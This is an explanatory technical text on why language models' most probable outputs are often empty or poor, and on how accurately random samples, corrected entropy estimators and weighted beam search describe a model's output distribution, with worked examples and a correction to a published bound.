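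Experiments that change the amount of noise support this explanation. As Yoshida recounts, Ott and colleagues added copies of the source sentence to the training data as if they were translations. When these copies made up 1% of the data, beam search with a beam size of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU. At 10%, the scores of all decoding methods except greedy search fell by more than half. Yan and colleagues instead removed sentence pairs that were in the wrong language or badly matched. The average quality of the model's ten most probable translations improved, but their ranking was still no better than chance. Noise therefore explains some, but not all, of the errors in the model's most probable outputs.

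Sentence length provides another test. Longer sentences have more possible translations, so the probability of each one falls roughly exponentially with length. If the probability of the empty output falls more slowly, the empty output will be the mode more often for long sentences, even though it is less probable for them. Yoshida and colleagues found both effects in their Chinese–English model, whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences overall. If the model had tended more and more to leave sentences untranslated as they got longer, the empty output would have become more probable with length. The result doesn't show where the empty output's small probability came from, since a training fault could produce the same pattern.

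### When the mode is better than the samples

Other kinds of noise spoil the samples but leave the mode intact. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1-in-10 chance of being misspelled. A model that fits these stories perfectly will produce about ten misspellings per sample. The probability of a sample with none is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. (The paper misprints this as 10^-100, which is the probability that every word is misspelled.) Getting one clean story would take almost 40,000 draws on average.

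The mode has no misspellings, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any particular error. Noise such as misspellings takes so many forms that no single one is very probable. Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution removes much of this noise, which is one reason practitioners do it.

In this example, the misspelled samples faithfully reflect the model's distribution, while the clean mode shows what the stories would look like without the noise. Which is more useful depends on the researcher's question. For example, a researcher needs the samples to estimate how often the model makes mistakes.

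### Does the number of good answers predict how good the mode is?

The noise and spread explanations both imply that bad modes should be more common in tasks with many good outputs. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this by comparing their translation models with their grammar-correction model of the same design, since there are usually only a few sensible ways to correct a sentence.

They could not count every good output, so they measured how much people's answers differed. For each sentence, they counted the word changes needed to turn one human answer into another, averaged this count over all pairs of answers, and divided by the average answer length. By this measure, translation was significantly more uncertain than grammar correction at every sentence length.

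The models differed in the same way:

| | Grammar correction | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide beams | Quality levels off | Quality drops sharply |
| Sentences for which exact search finds the mode within 1,000 runs of the model | Nearly all | About half |
| Sentences for which the beam's candidates cover half of the probability | About 75% of one test set, with a beam of 10 | Very few, even with a beam of 1,000 |

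The grammar model's modes were also not too short, so the same kind of network can have bad modes in one task and good ones in another.

Within each task, the pattern was weaker. Sentences with more varied human answers tended to have less probability in their 100 best candidates, with a correlation of −0.53 for translation and −0.51 and −0.23 for the two grammar test sets. The correlation between variation in human answers and greedy search errors was only about 0.2. These figures measure the spread of the distribution and the difficulty of the search, so they don't directly show that uncertain sentences have worse modes.

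Two tasks are also a small sample, and translation and grammar correction differ in other ways. A copy of the input is a useless translation but often a nearly perfect grammar correction, so copying, a common kind of noise, does much less harm in grammar correction. Riley and Chiang (2022) ran a more controlled comparison, which Yoshida describes. They trained translation models on source sentences with varying amounts of text removed, so the task ranged from ordinary translation to writing anything at all. The more of the source the models had, the less their outputs suffered from wrong lengths and repetition. This makes it more likely that the number of acceptable outputs matters, and not some other difference between translation and grammar correction.

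### Modes of larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of three general language models with 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA-7B is a base model, trained only to predict text. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it with further training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model 1,000 instructions:

| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty reply |
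|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

Even Guanaco's most probable output was empty for about one instruction in 13, though it would hardly ever give an empty reply in practice. LLaMA's high figure is harder to interpret because stopping immediately, which is a mistake for an assistant, can be a correct prediction about web text.

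For Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes came from open-ended instructions. Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when the instruction was to recite the Declaration of Independence, but it was empty when the instruction was to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. Length was not the problem, since a good paragraph could easily be shorter than 151 tokens. The probability is spread over a huge number of ways to praise a university, whereas there is only one correct way to recite the Declaration.

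Some of the other bad modes came directly from the training data. Alpaca's mode was a "no output" tag for 46 of the 1,000 instructions. This tag appears 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, or about once in 1,900. If a model gave the tag this probability for every instruction, the tag would be its mode whenever no other reply had a probability above about 0.0005.

Guanaco's mode was often a phrase from the instruction, and LLaMA's often repeated the instruction. When Yoshida blocked empty replies from LLaMA, 17.2% of the new modes were the same fragment of typesetting code. Blocking one bad output can therefore expose another, and fixing the output length in advance would not reliably help with these models. But many non-empty modes were good. In random selections of ten, nine of Alpaca's and eight of Guanaco's were high quality, although some of Guanaco's contained factual errors.

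A refusal can become the mode in the same way. Yoshida notes that refusals use very similar wording, so a refusal might be the mode even if its probability is only 1%. If the other 99% is spread evenly over more than 99 different answers, each is less probable than the refusal. Someone who checked the model's honesty by looking only at the mode would then conclude that the model declines to answer, even though it answers 99 times out of 100.

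*Post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may improve a model's most probable output by reducing the variety of its replies. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times, and 18 of the sonnets began with "Upon". With so little variety, the most probable reply might well be a real sonnet.

### What is known about models from 2025 and 2026?

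No published study appears to examine the exact modes of a language model from 2025 or 2026, although related search methods do work on recent models. *BEAVER* (2025) repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply to calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's reply satisfies a given rule, but it is not designed to find the mode.

The closest evidence comes from *power sampling*, which favours replies that already have high probability under the model. It raises the probability of each complete reply to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\alpha = 4$, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable reply. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens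 each token's distribution separately.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that approximate power sampling from a base model roughly matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely than the samplers do, but the gains were inconsistent and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps because it finds replies that are already likely under the base model, not because it matches the sharpened distribution accurately.

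*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search with a beam size of 5 consistently produced better translations than random sampling at temperature 0.7, including for systems built on large language models. So moderately favouring probable outputs still often helps.

A good model's most probable output can be empty because a long answer has a low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 500-token solution to a maths problem has a probability of only about 7 × 10^-12. An empty reply with a probability of one in a million would be more than 100,000 times as probable.

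## How accurately do random samples describe the distribution?

A model whose most likely output is odd may still give sensible replies most of the time, and ancestral sampling directly tests this. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats repeated sampling as *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means estimating quantities from random draws. Averages estimated this way need no correction, but entropy estimates are usually too low. Samples drawn at a different temperature describe a different distribution.

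### Averages and their error

Take any property of a reply that has a numerical value, such as its length, or a score of 1 if the reply names Canberra and 0 if it doesn't. Call this value $f(y)$. Its average over the whole output distribution is

$$\mu = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, f(y).$$

A random sample is the reply $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, so the expected value of $f$ for one sample is this same sum. The average of $f$ over $n$ samples has the same expected value, so it is unbiased for any $n$, even when the samples cover hardly any of the probability mass, as happened with the hardest translation test sets.

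More samples reduce the scatter. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $f$ for one sample, the average of $n$ independent samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a given $\sigma$, this error doesn't depend on the number of possible replies. For a yes-or-no property with probability $p$, the typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the Canberra example this is $0.48/\sqrt{n}$, or 15 percentage points with ten samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

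Small samples often leave out less common answers. Sydney has a probability of 20%, so the chance that four samples all miss it is 0.8^4, or 41%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a researcher needs 14 samples if its probability is 20%, and 299 if its probability is 1%.

| Samples | Typical error in Canberra's 64% | Chance of missing Sydney | Chance of missing the empty reply | Average entropy estimate (true value 1.43 bits) |
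|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 41% | 85% | 0.90 bits |
| 10 | 15 points | 11% | 66% | 1.19 bits |
| 100 | 5 points | almost 0% | 2% | 1.41 bits |

### Why a few samples understate entropy

The last column shows a problem that doesn't arise when estimating an average. The entropy of the output distribution is still easy to estimate, because it is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which the model gives exactly for every sampled reply. Semantic entropy is harder to estimate because it depends on the probability of each *answer*, which is a sum over every phrasing, including phrasings that no sample contains.

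Researchers usually estimate entropy by putting the observed frequencies into the entropy formula in place of the true probabilities. This *plug-in* estimate is too low on average, even though the frequencies themselves are right on average. For example, two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. Similarly, a set of samples that misses an answer makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is, and a single sample always gives an estimate of zero.

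McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the error in small-sample estimates of semantic entropy on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true semantic entropy of a real model's answers is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 samples as the reference. Estimates from ten samples, the usual number in this literature, were too low on average. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so the real shortfall is presumably a little larger.

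The shortfall also varies from question to question, so correcting every estimate by the same amount won't fix it. The plug-in estimate is correctly zero when a model always gives the same answer, but it is too low when the model spreads its probability over dozens of answers, because ten samples can't include them all. The mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, which has general-knowledge questions with one correct answer each, and between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers.

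Other steps can raise the estimate. If the grouping model fails to recognise two replies as equivalent, it splits one meaning into two and adds entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also points out that the original implementation of semantic entropy averages $-\log p$ over the meanings it found, which is correct only if those meanings are random draws. If each distinct meaning counts once, rare meanings get as much weight as common ones. That calculation gives 2.67 bits instead of 1.43 when applied to the exact probabilities in the Canberra example.

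### Correcting for unseen answers

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a few captured animals, and language model researchers have borrowed their methods. One standard method starts with the *Good–Turing* estimate of the total probability of answers that haven't appeared yet, which is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If many answers have appeared only once, many others probably remain unseen.

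Suppose ten draws give seven Canberras, two Sydneys and one Melbourne. One answer appeared once, so the estimated missing probability is 1/10. (The true figure is 0.04, for the empty reply.) The *Chao–Shen* estimator then multiplies the observed frequencies by 0.9, which gives adjusted probabilities $\tilde p_i$ of 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, and computes

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\tilde p_i \log_2 \tilde p_i}{1 - (1 - \tilde p_i)^n}.$$

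The denominator is the chance that an answer with that probability would appear in $n$ draws. It is almost 100% for Canberra, 86% for Sydney and 61% for Melbourne. Dividing by it gives rarer answers extra weight, to make up for similarly rare answers that the sample missed. The plug-in estimate from these ten draws is 1.16 bits, and the corrected estimate is 1.45, close to the true 1.43.

The correction does little when no answer appears only once. With seven Canberras and three Sydneys, it raises the estimate from 0.88 to just 0.90. If all ten answers are different, the estimated missing probability is 1 and the formula breaks down. McCabe and colleagues handle such cases by also estimating the number of meanings from how strongly the replies imply one another. Their version had a lower error than the plug-in estimate for every model and question set, and on BioASQ the error fell to between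 0.69 and 0.83. But for three questions, their estimate was about ten times too high even with 100 samples, because a very rare second meaning had turned up early.

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) tested a further refinement on 72 artificial distributions, whose entropy they could calculate exactly. Their method estimates the missing probability, calculates how much ten draws would be expected to miss if that estimate were right, and adjusts the estimate until the two figures agree. It had the lowest average error of the methods they compared whenever there were more possible answers than samples. In these cases, the methods with the least bias tended to have the most variance, so removing all the bias would not necessarily improve the estimate.

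In general, no unbiased estimator of entropy exists for a fixed number of samples. *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (2014) gets around this by leaving the number open. The researcher draws one reply and then keeps drawing until the same answer comes up again. If that happens on the $N$th further draw, the estimate is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1},$$

or zero if $N = 1$. For a first answer with probability $p$, this averages exactly $-\ln p$. The first draw picks each answer with its own probability, so the overall average is the entropy, measured with natural logarithms. In the Canberra example the wait averages four further draws, but it averages 25 if the first reply happens to be empty. A single run is also very noisy, so this method would rarely suit a researcher with a budget of ten samples.

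### Bayesian and adaptive estimators

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate entropy by considering many possible answer distributions. They average the entropies of these distributions, weighting each by how plausible the samples make it. To allow for unseen answers, they use 200 training questions to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers to a question are likely to have.

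It also uses the probabilities of the sampled replies to set a minimum for each meaning, since a meaning is at least as probable as all the distinct replies seen so far that express it, combined. After one draw of "Sydney", the minimum for Sydney is 0.20, whereas one phrasing of "Canberra" gives Canberra a minimum of only 0.08 and leaves 0.92 of the probability unaccounted for. A single sample can therefore give a useful estimate, particularly if the reply's probability is close to 1.

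The range of plausible entropies shows how uncertain the estimate still is. An adaptive version keeps sampling until the variance falls below a chosen threshold, so it takes more samples for difficult questions. Ciosek and colleagues report that it detected wrong answers as well as the standard method with only 59% of the samples. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a related method needed about 50% fewer samples at low budgets. When their budget averaged five samples per question, many questions about a supplied passage needed only one or two, while most questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, used close to the full budget.

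Both savings refer to detecting wrong answers, as measured by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. These results don't show that an equally accurate entropy estimate needs half as many samples, because a score can rank answers well without describing the distribution accurately. For example, McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of the number of meanings flagged wrong answers better than any of their entropy estimates did.

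Part of Sun and colleagues' improvement also came from deliberately varying important words to find new meanings. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, using Llama-3.1-8B and two samples per question, the full method had an AUROC of 0.855. This fell to 0.823 without the deliberate variation, and to 0.759 with ordinary sampling and no Bayesian estimate.

McCabe and colleagues found that weighting sampled replies by their probabilities gave almost the same answer distribution as counting them, while Ciosek and colleagues found their probability floors essential for good results. These findings are compatible, because rescaling the sampled replies' probabilities to sum to 1 discards the information about how much probability the sample misses. Weighting can make the estimate worse if a reply drawn twice counts twice, because the reply's probability then affects both how often it is drawn and how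 much each draw counts. With many samples, Canberra's share then tends to 48%, as it would at a temperature of 0.5.

### What temperature and truncation change

More samples bring an estimate closer to the distribution they came from, which is the model's own distribution only if the temperature is 1 and there is no truncation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write the effect of a temperature $T$ on a single choice as

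$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so Sydney goes from 2.5 to 6.25 times as probable as any one phrasing of "Canberra". As a result, Canberra's total share falls from 64% to 48% and Sydney's rises from 20% to 37%.

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 has a similar effect. It keeps Sydney and Melbourne, which together have a probability of 0.32, and then adds phrasings of Canberra until the total exceeds 0.5. It needs only three of the eight phrasings and drops the other five. Canberra then has 0.24 of the remaining 0.56, or 43%, and Sydney has 36%.

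| Sampling settings | Canberra | Sydney | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 64% | 20% | 1.43 bits |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 55% | 32% | 1.39 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 48% | 37% | 1.52 bits |
| Top-p 0.5 | 43% | 36% | 1.53 bits |
| Temperature 0.25 | 15% | 75% | 1.07 bits |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.06 bits |

Lowering the temperature can therefore make the model's favoured meaning look less probable, and below about 0.44 it makes Sydney the most common answer. Ten thousand samples at a temperature of 0.5 would put Canberra at 48%, give or take half a point, and nothing in them would show that the true figure is 64%.

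Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also raises the semantic entropy here, even though the entropy of the eleven individual replies falls from 3.35 to 2.95 bits. Mattei and Loureiro show that for a single choice, such as the choice among these replies, a higher temperature always means higher entropy. This doesn't have to hold once the replies are grouped. Here, cooling evens out the shares of Canberra and Sydney before it eventually makes Sydney dominant.

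Mattei and Loureiro also dispute the common claim that raising a language model's temperature always makes its output more diverse. For example, suppose token A begins 90% of replies and leads to 1,024 equally likely endings, while token B begins the other 10% and always leads to the same ending. At temperature 1, the entropy is about 9.5 bits. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers A's share to 75%, so more replies have the same ending and the entropy falls to 8.3 bits.

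### Which settings do researchers use?

Many papers follow Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who developed semantic entropy into a widely used test for invented answers. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and generated a separate answer at 0.1, which they marked as right or wrong. The table compares this setup with other studies. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) introduced several uncertainty measures that need only the text of the replies. In *Monte Carlo Temperature* (2025), Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues vary the temperature from one sample to the next.

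| Study | Samples per question | Sampling settings | Answer marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | Temperature 1 | Separate answer at temperature 0.1 |
| McCabe and colleagues | Usually 10 | Temperature 1, no top-k or top-p | Separate answer at temperature 0.1 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Varies | Temperature 1 | Separate answer at temperature 0.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Average of 1 to 10 | Temperature 1 | Three answers at temperature 1 |
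| *Generating with Confidence* | 20 | Temperature 1 and top-p 1, but 0.6 and 0.9 for LLaMA 2 | The samples themselves |
| Cecere and colleagues | 5 | Temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1 | Separate answer at temperature 0.1 |

A temperature of 1 is the right choice for describing the model's own distribution, but the separate answer, generated at 0.1, can be one that is unlikely under that distribution. In the Canberra example, this answer would be "Sydney" 99% of the time, while the samples would mostly be "Canberra". The uncertainty score would then describe a distribution in which the marked answer has a probability of only 20%.

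Cecere and colleagues chose their settings because no single temperature worked best for every model and question set. When they used semantic entropy to detect wrong answers, the best temperature for Falcon-40B was 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on arithmetic problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1 on the same trivia questions. On average across all their tests, varying the temperature gave an AUROC 3.77% below that of the best temperature for each case. The gap was 5.34% for a fixed temperature chosen for its performance on other models and question sets, and 5.85% for a random fixed temperature.

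They conclude that varying the temperature is statistically comparable to using the best fixed temperature. Some gaps were still sizeable, such as an AUROC of 0.754 instead of 0.824 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions. Samples drawn at five temperatures also come from a mixture of five distributions. In the Canberra example, that mixture gives Sydney 47% and Canberra 41%, so it would be a bad way to find out which answer the model prefers.

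In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that the usual fixed temperatures produce badly calibrated confidence in meanings, and that tuning a single temperature improves calibration. Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is a sensible goal for a system that warns users about unreliable answers, but it differs from describing the model, because a faithful set of samples from an overconfident model should show the overconfidence.

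The two goals are easy to confuse. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests temperatures from 0.3 to 1 and describes lower ones as underestimating uncertainty and higher ones as adding noise unrelated to it. If uncertainty means the spread of the output distribution, a temperature of 1 adds no noise, because the variation it produces is what the researcher is trying to measure.

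### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they give an answer. Each sample then contains its own reasoning $r$ as well as an answer $a$, and the probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Counting answers across independent samples gives an unbiased estimate of this average, and the typical error still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The method doesn't require comparing the chains of reasoning or grouping them by meaning.

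An answer's token probability after a single reasoning chain can differ from how often the model gives that answer. Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning chains lead to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and that the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever conclusion it has just reached. It will answer "Canberra" about 70% of the time, but a researcher who looks at the token probabilities after one chain will find 0.99 for Canberra, or 0.01 if the chain led to Sydney. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of distortion in models that take images as well as text. Reasoning made these models overconfident and their token probabilities a less reliable guide to uncertainty.

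Sampling avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They tested three open models on 17 tasks and compared two signals of whether an answer was right. One was *self-consistency*, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The other was the confidence written out in the model's response, averaged over the samples that gave that answer.

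| Average AUROC on mathematics tasks | 2 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Stated confidence | 0.734 | 0.814 |
| Average of the two | 0.842 | 0.884 |

Self-consistency also did worse than stated confidence on average in the other subjects, though it did better on law questions. With gpt-oss-20b, it was much weaker after long reasoning than after short reasoning when both used the same total number of tokens. Long reasoning may already have ruled out the alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples, but Del and colleagues did not establish the cause.

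Some of the weakness comes from using so few samples. With two samples, self-consistency can only be 50% or 100%, so it can only sort questions into two groups. It is also biased upwards, because the researcher picks the most common answer after seeing the samples. In the Canberra example, two samples give an average self-consistency of 73%, although no answer has a probability above 64%. A model that accurately stated a confidence of 64% would look slightly underconfident by comparison.

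Del and colleagues used the settings that each model's developer recommends. gpt-oss-20b ran at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, so its samples come from the unaltered distribution. Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Judging by the Canberra example, frequencies from those two models could differ noticeably from the unaltered distribution even with unlimited samples. When a model reasons at length, these settings affect every token of the chain, so they change which lines of reasoning it follows as well as how it phrases the answer.

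### What commercial interfaces reveal

Researchers who run an open model themselves can set the temperature to 1, turn off truncation and record the probability of every token. Users of a commercial service may not be able to do all of this. McCabe and colleagues note that providers don't always return the probabilities of replies. Cecere and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through an interface that returned only text, so they could count its answers but not calculate the uncertainty measures that need probabilities.

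A user who sees only the text of the replies can still count them, which is enough to estimate answer frequencies without bias and to apply the Good–Turing correction. The covered mass and the probability floors of the Bayesian methods require reply probabilities. A hidden default setting would be a bigger problem than missing probabilities. *Generating with Confidence* used the default settings of OpenAI's interface and of the open models it tested, and LLaMA 2's defaults included both cooling and truncation. If an interface applies such a default without disclosing it, a user who sees only text cannot tell whether a 48% share of "Canberra" replies reflects the model's own distribution or a cooled version of it.

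## When does a beam describe the distribution better than samples?

When a model puts most of its probability on a few short answers, ten random samples contain many repeats. Beam search returns ten different replies, along with the model's exact probability for each. It can describe the distribution more accurately than sampling, but only if the replies it omits hold little probability or give much the same average as the ones it includes. Some short factual answers meet this requirement, but long replies seldom do. Beam search also needs the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

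### What a beam leaves out

A beam of ten gives zero weight to every output outside it, and in translation those outputs hold most of the probability. In the English–French model that Ott and colleagues studied, a beam of 5 covered 14.6% of the probability mass and a beam of 200 covered 22.4%, nearly as much as 10,000 random samples.

A better search algorithm would cover little more probability than beam search does. Stahlberg and colleagues extended exact search to find the $n$ most probable outputs instead of just the mode. Their version keeps the best $n$ complete outputs found so far and drops any partial output less probable than the $n$th. For $n = 100$, the exact list held less than 0.001 more probability than the beam search list in every setup except Finnish–English translation. Beam search often misses the mode, but missing an empty translation with a probability of 0.0005 barely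 changes the total. It is therefore reasonable to treat a beam of width $M$ as the $M$ most probable replies when calculating covered mass.

The replies a beam omits may also differ systematically from the ones it finds, as they did in translation, where beam outputs were usually too short.

### Why each candidate needs a weight

In a set of random samples, a reply's frequency reflects its probability. A beam lists each reply once, whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.002, so a plain average over the beam gives rare and common replies the same weight. In the Canberra example, the beam contains all eleven replies, but a plain average over them would give Sydney a share of 1/11, or 9%, instead of 20%.

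Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, dealt with this by weighting each candidate by its probability. For candidates $b_1, \dots, b_M$, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}.$$

They describe this as a form of *importance sampling*, a statistical method that draws some outcomes too often and then corrects for this with weights. But the method is only guaranteed to work if every relevant outcome has some chance of being drawn. Replies outside the beam have no chance, so the weights correct the proportions within the beam but can't account for the replies it leaves out.

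Malinin and Gales also tried flatter weights, raising each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling. With $T = 10$, a candidate 2.5 times as probable as another gets only 1.1 times its weight. This helped their translation systems detect unfamiliar inputs but made detection worse in speech recognition, where they kept $T = 1$. They suggest that this is because a sentence has many good translations, all of them informative, whereas a recording has only one correct transcription. Flatter weights no longer match the model's own probabilities, so the setting that improved detection in translation was less faithful to the model.

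### Duplicates and the dissimilarity score

Fadeeva and colleagues measured how often random samples repeat themselves. They drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. About 30–50% of the samples were duplicates of earlier ones when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when answers were eight or more tokens long.

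The Canberra example is much like these short answers. On average, ten draws contain 6.5 different replies, so about 35% are duplicates, and the distinct replies cover 64% of the probability, compared with 96% for a beam of ten.

Duplicate samples are informative if the researcher sees only text, because repetition is then the only sign that a reply is common. Once the researcher knows a reply's exact probability, drawing it again adds no information about how common it is.

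Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replaced samples with beams in several measures of uncertainty. The simplest is *dissimilarity*, which measures how far the model's possible replies differ in meaning from the answer it gave. Let $y^*$ be that answer and $s(y, y^*)$ its similarity to another reply $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another to measure similarity. The score is the average over the whole output distribution:

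$$U = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - s(y, y^*)\bigr).$$

If similarity is 1 for replies with the same meaning and 0 for all others, the score is the probability that the model gives a different answer. For "Sydney" in the Canberra example, the score is 0.80.

The sampling estimate is the plain average of $1 - s$ over $M$ random samples, while the beam estimate is an average over the beam with the weights above:

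$$\hat U_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y_i, y^*)\bigr), \qquad \hat U_{\text{beam}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\bigr).$$

### Comparing the two errors

Let $m$ be the beam's covered mass. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ be the average dissimilarity of the replies inside the beam and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ that of all the others, both weighted by probability. The true score combines the two:

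$$U = m\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{out}}.$$

The beam estimate is exactly $\mu_{\text{in}}$, so its error is

$$\mu_{\text{in}} - U = (1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}).$$

The sampling estimate is unbiased and has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity across random replies. The beam therefore has the smaller mean squared error when

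$$(1-m)\,\lvert\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}\rvert < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

A beam that omits most of the distribution can still be accurate if the omitted replies are about as dissimilar to the answer as the included ones. This requirement becomes hard to meet for larger beams if the covered mass grows slowly. The standard deviation of a score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5. Given the average coverage that Ott and colleagues found, a beam of 5 can be more accurate than five samples only if the average scores inside and outside the beam differ by no more than 0.26. For a beam of 200 compared with 200 samples, the limit is 0.046. Going from 5 to 200 candidates reduces the sampling error by a factor of more than six, but reduces the mass the beam omits only from 85% to 78%.

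### How much covered mass is enough?

The average outside the beam is usually unknown, so Fadeeva and colleagues also give a condition that depends only on the covered mass and the number of candidates. They state that the beam is always more accurate if

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}},$$

which is 0.842 for ten candidates. This condition is wrong. The proof replaces the gap between the two averages with its largest possible value, 1, and $\sigma$ with its largest possible value, 0.5. Using the largest gap is safe, because it makes the beam's error as large as it could be. But using the largest $\sigma$ also makes the sampling error as large as it could be. A guarantee that the beam is better has to hold when the sampling error is small.

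Ten samples can give a more accurate estimate than a beam of ten even when the beam covers more than 0.842 of the probability. Suppose the beam covers 0.85, every reply inside it means the same as the answer, and every reply outside it means something else. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, so the beam's squared error is 0.0225. The variance of a single sample is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the average of ten samples has a mean squared error of 0.0128.

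A valid condition, which the paper does not give, follows from the law of total variance. The variance over all replies is at least as large as the part that comes from the difference between the two groups:

$$\sigma^2 \ge m(1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})^2.$$

If the two averages differ, the beam is therefore certain to be more accurate when

$$(1-m)^2(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})^2 < \frac{m(1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})^2}{M}.$$

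The gap cancels, leaving $M(1-m) < m$, or

$$m > \frac{M}{M+1}.$$

If the averages are equal, the beam estimate is exact. The threshold is 10/11, or 0.909, for ten candidates and 0.990 for 100. No lower threshold would work in every case, because the two methods are equally accurate at the threshold when all replies within each group have the same dissimilarity, as in the counterexample.

The version published at ICLR 2026 still contains the incorrect condition and its proof. The error doesn't affect the experiments or the earlier inequality, which includes the gap and $\sigma$.

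With Gemma 3 4B, the beam's covered mass exceeded 0.842 for 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions. The share was 40.9% for the shortest answers, 12.7% for four-token answers and 2.2% for the longest group. The paper doesn't report how many questions exceed 0.909, but it can't be more than 22.7%. So for at least three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions, we can't tell from covered mass alone that the beam is more accurate than samples.

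### The Canberra example with beams

Falling short of the threshold doesn't make the beam worse. The table applies both methods to the answer "Sydney", with each beam holding the most probable replies:

| Candidates | Covered mass | Sydney's share of the beam | Canberra's share of the beam | Beam error | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 63% | 0% | 0.425 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 42% | 33% | 0.217 | 0.200 |
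| 5 | 0.56 | 36% | 43% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 25% | 60% | 0.050 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 21% | 67% | 0.008 | 0.126 |

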